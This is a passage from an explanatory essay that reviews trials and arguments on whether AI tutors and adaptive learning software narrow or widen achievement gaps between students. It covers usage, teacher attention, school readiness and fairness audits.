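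Students at every starting level gained about the same amount from the program. Muralidharan and colleagues stress that the relative gains were much greater for weaker students, who learned very little without it. Larger relative gains don't narrow the gap if the absolute gains are equal. Suppose a strong student would gain 20 points without the program and a weak student 2, and the program adds 15 for each. With the program, the weak student learns more than eight times as much and the strong student less than twice as much, but they finish as far apart as they would have without it.

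The third trial tested Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a Carnegie Learning course that combined a textbook with an adaptive tutor. RAND ran the trial in seven states with federal money and found no significant effect in the first year, but an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations in high schools in the second. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (2018) describes a later analysis of the data, in which Adam Sales and John Pane found that students who were more likely to master the sections they worked on may have benefited less. This could mean that weaker students gained more. But whether students mastered a section also depended on their teachers and schools, who often didn't follow the software's rule for moving on.

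None of these trials suggests that adaptive software widens gaps. ASSISTments seems to have narrowed one, and Mindspark had little effect on the gap. But all three trials combined the software with a textbook, teacher training or extra teaching, so the results don't isolate the software's effect.

### What the Stanford reviews found

Strong trials of generative AI in schools are still rare. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review for Stanford's AI Hub for Education, covers more than 800 papers and identifies 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the 20 tested a tool for students in American schools. The review describes AI's effect on educational equity as "largely unexamined".

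Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated the review in November 2026, when there were 52 strong papers. Five of the new papers tested tools for students in American schools, but most studied college students or other adults. The reviewers found "little new evidence" on whether AI reduces or reinforces inequities.

The update summarizes each of the 52 papers in a sentence or two. Six summaries mention whether results differed by students' prior knowledge or past performance. None gives results by family income, race, disability or home language. Some researchers may have tested for differences that the summaries don't mention, so six is a minimum.

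The school trials below also tend to use older models, such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer ones might teach better. *StudentBench* (summer 2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school, but that is weak evidence about seventh graders.

### Personalized practice in Taipei

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing personalization itself in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools, giving every student the same video lessons and chatbot. Half got practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other half, software chose how hard each new problem would be.

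The software estimated each student's starting level, learning speed and likely ceiling, based partly on how many serious attempts a problem took and how productively the student used the chatbot. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and gave the student the first problem from the sequence with the best predicted result. After each problem, it updated its estimates and repeated the process.

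On a written exam without AI, the students with personalized practice scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. The gain was 0.215 for self-described beginners and 0.008 for students with some Python experience. Chung and colleagues conclude that personalized practice may help "bridge the gap", and Walker and colleagues also write in their summary that the gains came especially from beginners.

The result is less certain when the difference is tested directly. In a model with both groups, beginners gained 0.249 standard deviations more from personalization than experienced students did (*p* = 0.066). With the fixed order, experienced students finished about 0.41 ahead of similar beginners, so personalization would cut the gap to about 0.17. But the 95% confidence interval ranges from beginners overtaking experienced students to the gap widening very slightly. The standard error of the interaction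 was twice that of the average effect, as in the invented trial.

Chung and colleagues also found that students gained 0.173 at less selective schools and 0.039 at more selective ones, but a difference that size could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.33). They planned both comparisons before the trial, which makes a chance finding less likely. The trial is the best evidence so far that personalizing practice with generative AI can narrow a gap, and I expect a larger one would find some narrowing. But a student who is new to Python isn't necessarily behind at school, and may catch up more easily than one who has struggled with math for years.

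The results also depend on whom the researchers counted. Of the 1,047 students who enrolled, they left out 94 who missed the exam, 29 flagged for cheating, and 154 seniors whose personalized software started a month late. With the seniors included, the average effect fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. The students with personalized practice also spent more time on about the same number of problems, which seems to account for nearly all their gain. The software may have held their attention better, but a school short of time would want to know whether beginners had to put in most of the extra hours.

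The researchers came from the University of Pennsylvania and National Taiwan University. They worked with the Taipei city government and the American Institute in Taiwan, which represents the United States there.

### A test by family income in England

The English trial of Medly, an AI tutor for science exams, is one of the few to report a result by family income. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) compared students in Years 9 and 10 (about 13 to 15 years old) who used Medly for about 30 minutes a week with classmates who reviewed the same topic in their own way. After four weeks, the Medly students scored 2.56 marks higher on a 35-mark test, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations.

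Harrison and colleagues then tested whether the effect differed for students eligible for free school meals, whose schools get extra money called the Pupil Premium. They found no clear evidence that it did. The estimated difference was 0.57 marks (95% confidence interval −2.25 to 3.39), but they don't state which group the positive number favors. When they analyzed the groups separately, the effect was 0.28 for eligible students and 0.35 for the others.

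The interval includes differences between the two groups that are nearly as large as Medly's average effect in one direction and larger in the other. The difference would have had to be about 4 marks for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial tested for a change in the gap and found none, but it could have missed quite a large one, so a school can't conclude that Medly is equally good for both groups.

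Dropout makes both results less certain. Of the 929 students who took the first test, 644 took the second, and the control group lost more students (33.2%) than the Medly group (27.7%). If the control students who left were mostly struggling, the remaining control group would look too strong and Medly's real effect would be larger than 0.33, but if they were mostly strong students, the effect would be smaller. Dropout among poorer students could also distort the comparison between them and other students.

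Medly paid an outside organization, WhatWorked Education, to carry out the evaluation. An AI system marked the tests, and the students' own teachers checked the marks, so a teacher who knew which students had used Medly could have been generous to them.

### When stronger students gained more

*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026), a trial of Google's Gemini in Sierra Leone, found the opposite pattern from Taipei. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 junior secondary math classrooms. For eight weeks, teachers in the treatment group used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their math lessons, with students working in pairs. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons (*p* = 0.029).

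According to Walker and colleagues, the effect was larger for students who started with higher math scores. If so, the gap in these classrooms grew even though the average student learned more. Personalization is less clearly the cause, since the tool was responding to two students at once. The stronger student in a pair may have done most of the typing, or stronger students may have been better at reading the explanations. The result is somewhat more believable because Google, which developed the tool and helped run the trial, had little reason to look for a widening gap.

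An average effect of zero can also hide a widening gap. Walker and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Lehmann and colleagues, in which university students in Germany and the Netherlands learned Python with or without ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT had no overall effect on learning, but it widened the gap for students who knew little beforehand.

Gaps can also widen between classrooms. In a trial in Türkiye with 193 teachers and 2,816 students, Sungu and colleagues gave some teachers a chatbot for planning lessons and writing materials. Average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell among students whose teachers had been performing below the median. Most teachers used the chatbot's materials with few changes, and perhaps the stronger teachers were better at noticing the bad ones. If poorer students are more likely to have weaker teachers, a tool like this could widen the gap between rich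 and poor students even if it treats everyone in the same classroom alike.

### When only the average is known

The trial of Google's LearnLM on the British math platform Eedi did not test whether the tool narrowed achievement gaps. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes the trial, which involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools. It randomly assigned 91 students to get prewritten hints when they made a mistake and 74 to chat with a tutor. For each chat, it also randomly assigned either a human to write the messages or LearnLM to draft them for a human to check. The humans approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's drafts with little or no editing.

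After a chat with LearnLM, students got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors is uncertain, with a plausible range from −1.4 to 12.4 points. Google and Eedi ran the trial, and several foundations fund Eedi's research.

The researchers adjusted for students' earlier performance but didn't report whether weaker or stronger students gained more. This matters because LearnLM's instructions varied with each student's predicted quiz score. LearnLM was told to use "brief, simple language" with students below 50% and to help those at 80% or above with more advanced concepts. This might have given weaker students explanations they could follow, or it might have given them less to learn. The trial could hardly have settled the question with only 74 tutored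 students. If the researchers had split them into two equal groups, the uncertainty about the difference would have been roughly 14 points either way.

The best-known warning about AI tutoring is also based mainly on average results. Hamsa Bastani, who later helped lead the Taipei trial, and colleagues studied about 1,000 high school math students in Türkiye. Some practiced with ordinary GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints based on teachers' guidance, and some without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that, compared with practicing without AI, ordinary GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17%. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable drop in exam scores.

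These averages don't show whether students who were already behind lost more, but they do suggest that practice scores are a bad way to measure the gap. If GPT-4 helps Ines and Tom both get nearly everything right in practice, the gap between them will seem to vanish and then reappear on the exam. A teacher who relied on the practice scores might stop giving Ines help she still needed.

Unrestricted access probably harms some students more than others, depending on how they use it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) collects six experiments that steered learners to use the same tool in different ways. In four of them, including Bastani's, steering learners away from having AI do the work raised their later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The paper also describes a study of Chinese secondary students in which the loss from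 AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as classmates without AI scored just as well. If students who are behind are more tempted to copy answers, unrestricted access will widen the gap. But students in the Chinese study chose how to use AI, so those who rushed may have differed in other ways too.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent Tennessee trial that was large enough to look for a modest difference in effects between groups of students. The trial tested a math practice platform called NUMI with and without an AI tutor. Walker and colleagues put the sample at 6,997 students in 20 middle schools. Students with the tutor worked more slowly and answered more accurately, but a week later they had not learned more overall. The tutor improved results on one practiced item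 when students had to get three answers right in a row before moving on.

With that many students, and half of them behind, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations between the AI tutor's effect on students who were behind and its effect on the rest, even before adjusting for earlier scores. Walker and colleagues report no results by group in their summary. The groups would be worth comparing, because the tutor could have helped some students and slowed others down with little change in the average.

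### Giving a tool only to students who are behind

As with human tutoring, a tool that helps all students equally can still narrow a gap if only the students who are behind get it. The Eedi trial partly worked this way, since the platform started a chat only after a student made a mistake. Students who received a hint after a mistake were about 13 percentage points less likely to get the next topic's first question right than students who had made no mistake. For students who chatted with LearnLM after a mistake, the difference was about 3 points. The groups could change from topic to topic, since the same student could make a mistake on one and not on the next.

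Khanmigo's largest trial, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some of them used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial math sessions. Using it raised their national ranking by about 1.3 percentiles each term, an effect of roughly 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations.

If students in these sessions started 0.8 standard deviations behind their classmates, a gain of 0.07 that their classmates didn't share would cut the gap to 0.73. That change is modest, and the AI may not have caused it. Oreopoulos and Low note that earlier studies found similar gains from Khan Academy without AI, and that students in this trial seldom asked Khanmigo for help.

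Tools can also narrow gaps between schools or countries while widening them within a class. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) gave students in Ghana a phone for an hour a week to study with Rori, a math tutor on WhatsApp. In this preliminary study of about 500 students, those with Rori gained 0.36 standard deviations more than the others. One of the researchers worked for Rising Academies, the school network that developed Rori. If results like this hold up, and similar tools do less for students in richer countries, the gap between countries would shrink. The gap between the strongest and weakest students in a Ghanaian classroom could still grow, as it seems to have done in Sierra Leone.

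## Who uses the tools and whom teachers help

How much Ines gains from an adaptive tutor depends partly on things outside the software. She has to spend time on it, her teacher has to notice when she is stuck, and her school has to have the tool and know how to use it. If Tom has an advantage in any of these, the gap between them can grow even if the software predicts both students' answers perfectly.

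The simplest case is a difference in time spent with the tutor. Suppose each hour adds 0.2 points to any student's score in June. Over 36 weeks, Tom's group averages 30 minutes a week and Ines's group averages 10. Tom's group gains 3.6 points and Ines's gains 1.2, so a 20-point gap between the groups grows to 22.4 points.

### Students who never log on

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two randomized trials behind the Stanford brief's finding that many students never used an AI platform. The trials involved 355 elementary students, more than 80% of them economically disadvantaged. Schools expected the students to use an AI literacy tutor for at least two 30-minute sessions a week, after school in one district and during the school day in the other.

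Some students worked alone, while others had a human tutor who encouraged them, fixed technical problems and checked in with them, but didn't teach reading. After school, the tutors were program staff, and during school they were middle schoolers who did well in English.

| | After school | During school |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the trial | 174 | 181 |
| Share who ever logged on, working alone | 61% | 53% |
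| Average minutes a week, working alone | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra minutes a week with a human tutor | 1.0 | 4.4 |

The averages include students who never logged on. In weeks when students working alone used the platform, they spent about 13 minutes on it after school and 26 during school. On average, they used it in only about four weeks of trials that lasted 14 to 31 weeks. The platform's provider says students typically start to benefit at 30 minutes a week.

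Over a whole trial, human support added about 22 minutes on the platform after school and 98 minutes during school. The after-school increase could be due to chance (95% confidence interval roughly −0.1 to 2.1 minutes a week). Still, any increase is a little surprising, because sessions with a human tutor set aside only 15 minutes for the platform. Human support didn't improve reading scores or raise the share of students who ever logged on. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, Robinson said this doesn't mean AI tutoring fails: "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

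Among students working alone, those who used the platform tended to have higher earlier scores and were less likely to receive special education. If the platform works, the students who most needed reading practice tended to get less of it. Nobody knows why they used the platform less. They may have found it dull, or their teachers may have given them other work. If that work helped them more than the platform would have, they were not worse off for using it less.

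How much students use the platform may depend as much on their school as on the students themselves. At one of the two schools in the daytime trial, students working alone averaged 3 minutes a week, and at the other they averaged 18. The 18-minute average comes from only 13 students, but it suggests that some schools have routines that get children onto the platform without a tutor beside them.

### The 5 percent problem

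Low use also affects how to read the evidence companies publish. In *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024), Laurence Holt looked at studies of popular math programs. A Khan Academy study of 99 districts reported an effect of 0.26 standard deviations for students who used the program for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7% of students did. Studies of DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL reported effects of 0.14 to 0.22, again for students who used the programs as recommended. Horn (2024), in *The solution for the 'other 95 percent' to learn math*, puts the share of students who did so at roughly 5% in each study.

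These students or their teachers chose to use the program a lot. Comparing them with everyone else may therefore overstate the program's effect by including gains that come from motivation, better teaching or help at home. Researchers call this selection bias.

The error can be large. Suppose a program teaches nobody anything. Of 1,000 students, the 50 keen ones who use it as recommended improve by 12 points over the year, and the other 950 improve by 8. Simply comparing the two groups makes the program appear to have an effect of 4 points, or 0.27 standard deviations if scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Comparing students with similar earlier scores removes some of this error, but students with the same September score can still differ in how hard they will work.

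If the whole 0.26 is real and the other 95.3% of students gain nothing, the average gain across all students would be 0.012 standard deviations. Even if every heavy user came from the half of students who started ahead, the gap between the two halves would grow by only about 0.024. While use is this low, a program is more likely to waste a school's money than to widen its gaps much. The risk of wider gaps grows if use increases, starting with students who are already ahead.

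It is less clear whether heavy users are usually ahead. Holt cites a 2022 study in Washington, DC, which found that the heaviest users of Zearn, another math program, were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in high-income areas. But other studies, including Khan Academy's, found no particular pattern.

Some programs may discourage weaker students. Stacy Marple, a researcher at WestEd, watched a seventh grader click each answer in turn because she didn't understand a question about isolating a variable. The program gave her no way to look up "isolate". In another class, few students watched the explanatory videos because the program counted a video as a hint and took points off, so students who needed more explanation risked losing more points.

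A randomized trial avoids selection bias if it compares all the students offered the program, including those who never log on, with all those who weren't. This gives a smaller estimate of the program's effect, but it is the effect a school should expect if it buys the program for all its students. Holt also suggests that schools pay companies only for the time students spend on the program. That would save money, but a company paid by the minute would earn as much for a minute of Tom's time as for a minute of Ines's, and Tom may be easier to keep on the program.

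### Whom teachers go back to

One argument for adaptive tutors is that they free teachers to help the students who need it most. In *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects*, Jin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) examined whom teachers help. They first interviewed nine middle school math teachers who used such software. The teachers wanted to spread their attention fairly and often put idle students first. One said that students who had already received help twice should probably get one-on-one time later, rather than more visits during class.

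The researchers then analyzed a year of records from the math tutor MATHia, covering 339 students in 14 classes. Teachers could press a button on the dashboard to record that they had helped a student. Students with earlier recorded help got help in 6.8% of their class sessions, compared with 2.6% for students without it.

Part of that difference reflects which students were idle, which classes they were in, and other factors. After adjusting for several of these, Jin and colleagues found that earlier help raised the odds of more help by 32%, which would raise a student's chance of a visit from 3% to about 3.9%. The pattern looks real but much weaker than in the raw percentages.

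They also report that about half the students received all the recorded help. Chance alone would produce some of this unevenness, because teachers recorded help in only 364 of 9,565 student sessions, or about one visit per student for the whole year. If teachers had chosen whom to visit at random, about a third of the students would still have received no help.

Teachers recorded roughly one visit for every two class sessions, so they probably left most of their help unrecorded. If they were more likely to press the button for students they were already watching, the records would exaggerate how often they returned to the same students.

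### Need, habit or a raised hand

Suppose a teacher visits Ines five times in a month and never visits Noor, a quiet student at the back. If Ines got stuck five times and Noor never did, the teacher was helping according to need, which most of the standards for judging unequal learning can allow. If both got stuck five times, but Ines raises her hand and sits near the teacher's desk, Noor has a fair complaint.

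The MATHia records can't distinguish these cases because they don't show who asked for help, where students sat or what the teacher did. The model behind the 32% figure adjusts for idle time and late starts but has no separate measure of struggling with the math. A student who found math hard all year would tend to get repeated visits, and the model could attribute some of those visits to habit.

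Some other results suggest that teachers respond to need. Students who had just learned new skills were less likely to get help in the next session. But students who had been idle were also slightly less likely to get help the next time, even though teachers in the interviews ranked idleness among the most urgent signals. Teachers may visit an idle student that day but not follow up in the next session.

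It's also unclear how much a student loses when the teacher doesn't help them. Help was correlated with learning in the same session but didn't predict more new skills in the next one. That could mean brief visits have little lasting effect, or that teachers visit students who would otherwise have learned even less.

Jin and colleagues suggest dashboards that show which students the teacher has rarely visited, and perhaps a soft limit on repeat visits to the same students. The dashboards seem useful under almost any standard of fairness. A limit is riskier because it could take help from students who need it every day. In NC State's press release about the study, *Teachers Tend to Help the Same Kids Repeatedly*, Jin says teachers have "their own definitions of fairness" and that the software should support them.

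An earlier study, *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of Teacher Practices in Supporting Student Learning and Engagement* by Karumbaiah, Borchers and colleagues, tracked the teacher's position with a sensor instead of relying on a button. It followed one veteran teacher in five seventh-grade classes for three days. Visits were almost unrelated to students' pretest scores, and only 14% went to the student who had been struggling or disengaged the longest. However, when the researchers tuned the method against visits that people had coded by hand, it detected only 17% of them. With so many visits missing, a real preference for weaker students could easily have gone undetected.

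### The same need, different attention

Recordings of online tutoring show more clearly who gets help, because they capture nearly everything a tutor says. In *Educator Attention*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 5,249 video sessions in which a human tutor taught reading to two young students at once. They trained language models to classify about 1.16 million remarks by whom each one addressed, then measured how long tutors spoke to each child.

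The weaker reader got slightly more attention on average, but this depended on who was in the pair.

| Pair | Extra attention for the weaker reader (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 2.3 |
| Weaker boy, stronger girl | 9.1 |
| Weaker girl, stronger boy | −1.4 |
| Two Black students | 8.6 |
| Weaker Black student, stronger non-Black student | About 0 |
| Two English learners | −4.6 |

In pairs of a boy and a girl, the figures are consistent with the weaker reader getting about 4 extra points of attention and the boy getting about 5. A weaker boy got both increases, while a weaker girl still got slightly less attention than the boy she was paired with.

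This is better evidence of unfairness than a tutor returning to the same child, because need doesn't explain why a weaker girl should get less than a weaker boy. It doesn't prove that tutors favored boys, though. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure what the children did, and tutors may have spent more time on boys because boys interrupted or wandered off more often. Even then, the girls would still have gotten less teaching.

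### Sending help to students who are behind

Teachers can change these patterns if they know whom to visit. In 2018, Kenneth Holstein and two colleagues tested Lumilo, a live display that shows teachers which students are idle, struggling, misusing the software or doing well. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lumilo directed teachers toward students who needed support, and that students scored higher on a test afterward than those in ordinary classes. Giving some students more help therefore doesn't have to lower the class average.

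Other dashboards may have the opposite effect. Jin and colleagues cite research in which dashboards led teachers to spread feedback more evenly across students of different performance levels. A dashboard can encourage equal treatment or extra help for students who are behind, depending on what it displays, and a company may make that choice without discussing it with teachers.

Hybrid tutoring, in which students practice with software while a human tutor supports several of them, raises the same question. It is attractive partly because it costs less. In one year-long trial described by Gurung and colleagues, each tutor worked with two students while two others used software, and the pairs switched on alternate days. State test scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.26 in a separate trial of continuous human tutoring. At a 30% lower cost per student, a school could tutor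 143 students for the price of 100, which might narrow an achievement gap more than giving fewer students slightly better tutoring.

Gurung and colleagues tested a way to divide tutors' time at one American middle school. All 635 students in the study practiced math with IXL in the fall. In the spring, tutors joined them by video twice a week. Tutors approached students who had scored below their grade's median on the previous year's state test, spending about 7.5 minutes with each per session. Students at or above the median got help only when they asked, usually for one to three minutes.

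For students near the median, the researchers compared growth on a standardized test with the national norm for their grade.

| Students near the median | Growth in the fall, software only | Growth in the spring, with tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median, tutors approached them | 1.19 times the norm | 2.18 times the norm |
| At or above the median, help on request | 1.46 times the norm | 1.70 times the norm |

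Growth improved more for students below the median than for those at or above it, by 0.75 of the norm (*p* = 0.065). That is only two or three points on a test with a standard deviation of 13 to 18. The difference was similar across the whole school and statistically significant, but students at or above the median grew slightly less relative to the norm than they had in the fall. A small part of the apparent narrowing of the gap may therefore have come from slower growth among students who were ahead.

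The gap in IXL skills instead favored the stronger students. Near the median, they led by about 2.2 skills in the fall and 3.7 in the spring. They may have moved through the software faster on their own, while the weaker students learned things that the test measured better.

The main weakness is that every student got tutors at the same time. No similar group continued with software alone in the spring, so anything else that changed could look like an effect of tutoring. For example, teachers might have given weaker students extra preparation for the state test.

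Errors in the winter test scores could also distort the comparison, because the test marks both the end of the fall period and the start of the spring one. If students had a bad day in winter, their fall growth would look too low and their spring growth too high. If the students below the median scored an average of one point too low that day, this alone would produce more than half of the 0.75 difference.

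Comparing students just above and just below the median avoids some of these problems, since they were similar but got very different amounts of help. The researchers found no significant difference in growth between the two groups (*p* = 0.58), though the estimate was imprecise. They think students further below the median benefited more, but their test of this was also inconclusive (*p* = 0.25). Approaching weaker students first is a sensible policy, and randomly assigning it to some classes in a trial could show whether it narrows the gap.

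### Which schools are prepared

The findings so far compare students whose schools had the tools. To compare schools, Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed 1,254 American principals between December 2025 and February 2026 for *AI Diffusion Gaps*. Ninety percent said their teachers were using generative AI by June 2025, up from about 20% two years earlier. Only 64% said staff had received any training on it, 58% said their school had no written policy, and 76% said it had no contract for AI tutoring.

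Campos and Singleton combined seven measures, including policies, training, AI tutoring and encouragement of student use, into an index of how far each school had integrated AI. Schools with more disadvantaged students scored lower, by 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations for each standard deviation of disadvantage. They conclude that the important inequality is in schools' ability to guide and supervise AI use, rather than in access to the tools.

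That gap is fairly small, and a low score isn't always a sign of neglect. Private schools scored about 0.39 standard deviations below traditional public schools, a much larger gap, yet few people would consider private schools deprived as a group. A school that deliberately keeps young children off chatbots would also score lower. In September 2026, New York City announced a one-year pause on students' use of generative AI through eighth grade, affecting nearly 600,000 children. The pause would put them behind only if the tools would have helped them.

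The survey leaves that question open because it measured integration, not learning. Fewer than 2% of the invited schools took part. The researchers weighted the answers to match schools nationally. They also paid a random selection of principals more to respond, so they could check whether reluctant principals gave different answers. The gaps remained, which makes the low response rate less worrying.

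District size accounted for about a third of the gap in AI integration between richer and poorer public schools. A large district can write one policy and train teachers for many schools, while a small one may have nobody to do this work. Principals' enthusiasm for AI predicted how much their schools used it but didn't explain why poorer schools were behind. Chicago Booth Review's *AI Inequity Is Developing in Schools* (2026) concludes that persuading principals might raise AI integration everywhere without closing the gap.

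Sofia Gonzalez teaches English learners near Chicago at a Title I school, which gets federal money because many of its students are poor. In *What Happens When AI Outruns Title I Schools?* (November 2026), she writes that many such schools are still trying to get access to tools like Claude and ChatGPT, and that their staff lack training. A recent survey at her school found little or no use of AI in daily work.

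She thinks access to tools is still a problem, whereas the economists think the problem is mainly support. She also says that the size of Chicago's school system makes it harder for its poorer schools to get AI tools, while in the national data large districts tend to do better. Both claims about size could be true if a large district has more specialists but takes longer to approve anything. Teachers could also be using a free chatbot at home while their school has no tool that it allows students to use.

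### The Gates Foundation's $400 million

Philanthropy could help poorer schools catch up, but the Gates Foundation's money is more likely to affect which AI tools exist than to pay for equal access to them. The foundation pledged $1 billion over two years for AI in education, health and farming around the world, according to Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality*. Lake (2026), in *The Gates Foundation is spending $400 million on AI in schools*, reports that 40% will go to education, including AI tutoring in the United States and abroad. Even if all of that 40% stayed in the United States, it would come to about $4 a year for each public school student.

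Some teachers told Lake that the spending could "end up widening" the divide it is supposed to close. One concern is that schools also need money to train staff. Siobhan Casey, a principal with 21 years in education, says she still has to check whether AI material is accurate and sets the right level of challenge. Schools with experienced teachers and time for planning can make these checks more easily.

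Bill Gates has written that AI will be either "the greatest equalizer" or the "worst source of injustice". In *Bill Gates' Stark Warning on AI in Education*, Walsh (2026) reports that Gates is more concerned about AI than he was a few years ago.

The foundation says it will test tools in schools with many low-income students, pair the tools with teacher training and have independent researchers evaluate them before expanding. That answers part of the teachers' objection, but the researchers would also need to report results separately for students who were behind and follow what happens after the trial. A tool might work well in a poor school while trainers are visiting, and much less well in the next school, which gets only the software.

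## Where researchers locate the conflict

Suppose that after a year on the program, Ines is further behind Tom than she was in September. Researchers tend to explain results like this in one of four ways:

- Personalization is fair in principle, but this program had the wrong goal.
- The program misjudged what Ines knew.
- Nobody could check whether the program treated her fairly.
- The trouble came from how the school used the program and what it rewarded.

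Many researchers accept more than one of these explanations, but each calls for a different remedy. A school could pay for a more accurate model when its own homework policy was holding Ines back.

### Different treatment as a form of fairness

The most optimistic view is that fairness requires personalization. Computer scientists use "individual fairness" to mean that a system should treat similar people similarly. Ines and Tom differ in what they know about fractions, so giving them the same lesson would ignore a difference that matters.

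Suk, commenting on a 2026 paper by Ying Cheng about fairness in testing and AI, describes personalization as a way of treating students and equity as a result, so the two don't compete as means and end. Holstein and Doroudi (2021), in *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education*, also point out that "all adaptive systems" treat students differently, and that schools often have to do so to avoid unequal outcomes.

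Computerized adaptive testing seems to be only a partial precedent for personalized tutoring. Adaptive tests match each question to the examinee's estimated ability, so two people can take the same test and see different questions. An easy question does a student little harm on a test, which only measures what she knows, but a tutor's questions are the lesson itself, so easy ones can limit what she learns.

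Suk also makes the best objection, which is that personalization won't reduce unjust gaps unless someone designs it to. Most AI recommendations aim for the highest expected result, such as the best average score, so Suk expects no consistent effect on gaps. There may be no conflict in principle, but a particular program could still be unfair. It is also harder to rule out a conflict when help is limited, as a teacher's time is.

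### Better models as the cure

A second group of researchers attributes most of the conflict to inaccurate estimates of what students need. If software uses these estimates to decide what to give students, and they are wrong more often for students who are behind, then a better model should make the software both more personalized and fairer. The clearest support comes from Doroudi and Brunskill's simulations, in which slower learners moved on too early.

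The Taipei trial is also encouraging. Chung and colleagues explain that ordinary knowledge tracing would have failed in their course because students rarely get a program right on the first try, so the software would have estimated that none of them had learned anything. Their richer model seemed to help beginners most. In an earlier pilot that set difficulty at random, harder problems helped students who already knew some Python more than they helped beginners, though the analysis covered only 28 students.

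Some developers try to make a model fairer by removing group differences from its predictions. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, calculate what this costs. If the predictor can't use group membership directly, then making its average prediction equal for two groups adds at least this much squared error:

*p*₀*p*₁Δ² / *R*²

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the groups' shares of the students, Δ is the gap that the best model predicts, and *R*² is the share of the variation in group membership that students' records explain. For two equal groups, a gap of 0.08 and an *R*² of 0.05, the loss in accuracy is 0.25 × 0.0064 / 0.05, or 0.032. With an *R*² of 0.20, it would be 0.008. The loss is larger at the lower *R*² because when students' records are only weakly related to group membership, the model has to distort its predictions a lot to cancel the gap.

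One such correction, tested on data from Eedi, removed nearly all of the predicted gap but lowered the model's AUC from 0.719 to about 0.64. The corrected model also overestimates how often students who are behind will succeed, so a tutor that offers help when predicted success is low will offer them less. Hounzinhin and colleagues conclude that developers should let the model predict the gap and address fairness in the decision about who gets help.

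That conclusion also leads to the main objection to relying on better models. Suppose a minute of help adds 0.2 points to Tom's score and 0.1 to Ines's. A program that predicts these gains perfectly and is built to maximize the total score will give every minute to Tom.

Hounzinhin and colleagues found much the same in a simulation. They gave a tutor the actual equations that governed its simulated students' learning. When they set it to maximize average knowledge, it left behind the group that gained less from each unit of help. In the setting with the largest difference between groups, it stopped helping that group altogether.

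They then set a tutor to narrow the knowledge gap without letting either group's average fall below a set minimum, so that neither could lose. The gap shrank by 0.10 to 0.18, though the tutor gave 9 to 14% more help in total. Without the minimums, the gap shrank about as much, but partly because the group that was ahead learned less. Giving extra help to the group that was behind worked at least as well as the tutor with minimums. These results come from one simulator, which the researchers built themselves, but the arithmetic with Tom and Ines doesn't depend on it and still shows that accuracy can't determine whom to help.

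### Checking when everyone gets something different

Other researchers, including Demszky and colleagues, worry that personalization makes fairness hard to verify. People usually show that a decision was unfair by pointing to a similar person who got something better. If every student gets different work, there may be no such person.

A program that uses 20 yes-or-no facts about each student has more than a million possible combinations. If all of them were equally likely, there would be about a one-in-nine chance that at least two students in a school of 500 would match on all 20. Real facts about students tend to go together, so matches would be more common. But a language model that reads a whole essay draws on far more than 20 facts.

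Teachers often can't see the reasons for a decision either. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Practical principles for stakeholders* says that companies tell schools very little, for example about why their software puts a student in a particular category.

One reply is that an auditor can invent two similar students instead of finding them. In a counterfactual test, she gives the program the same answers twice under different names. She can also examine the program's rules and its results across many students rather than judge single lessons. Hounzinhin and colleagues propose an audit in three parts: write down how the system works and test that it does what the description implies, compare its predictions with what students in each group did, and compare what happens to students under different policies.

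Some designs make a tutor's decision rules easier to inspect. *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (2026) describes a tutor that uses language models but makes its decisions with a separate layer of rules. Educators could add a rule that every student gets encouragement after a certain number of errors, so that the tutor doesn't neglect quiet students. This rule would control only when encouragement comes, so an auditor would still have to check whether the wording differs by group.

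Meng and colleagues found that the same mastery threshold can be lenient in one model and severe in another, so auditors can't rely on the rules alone, even for an adaptive tutor. An auditor who reads "move on at 0.95" also has to know which model produces the number. Average results can mislead too, because they can hide larger differences on individual skills.

Auditing rules and results addresses most concerns about groups, if someone has the data and the time. It helps less when a parent asks about one child. An audit might show that students who start behind do well on average, even though Ines spent six weeks on fractions she already knew. To help her, the school needs a record of what the program decided and why, and a teacher who can change the decision.

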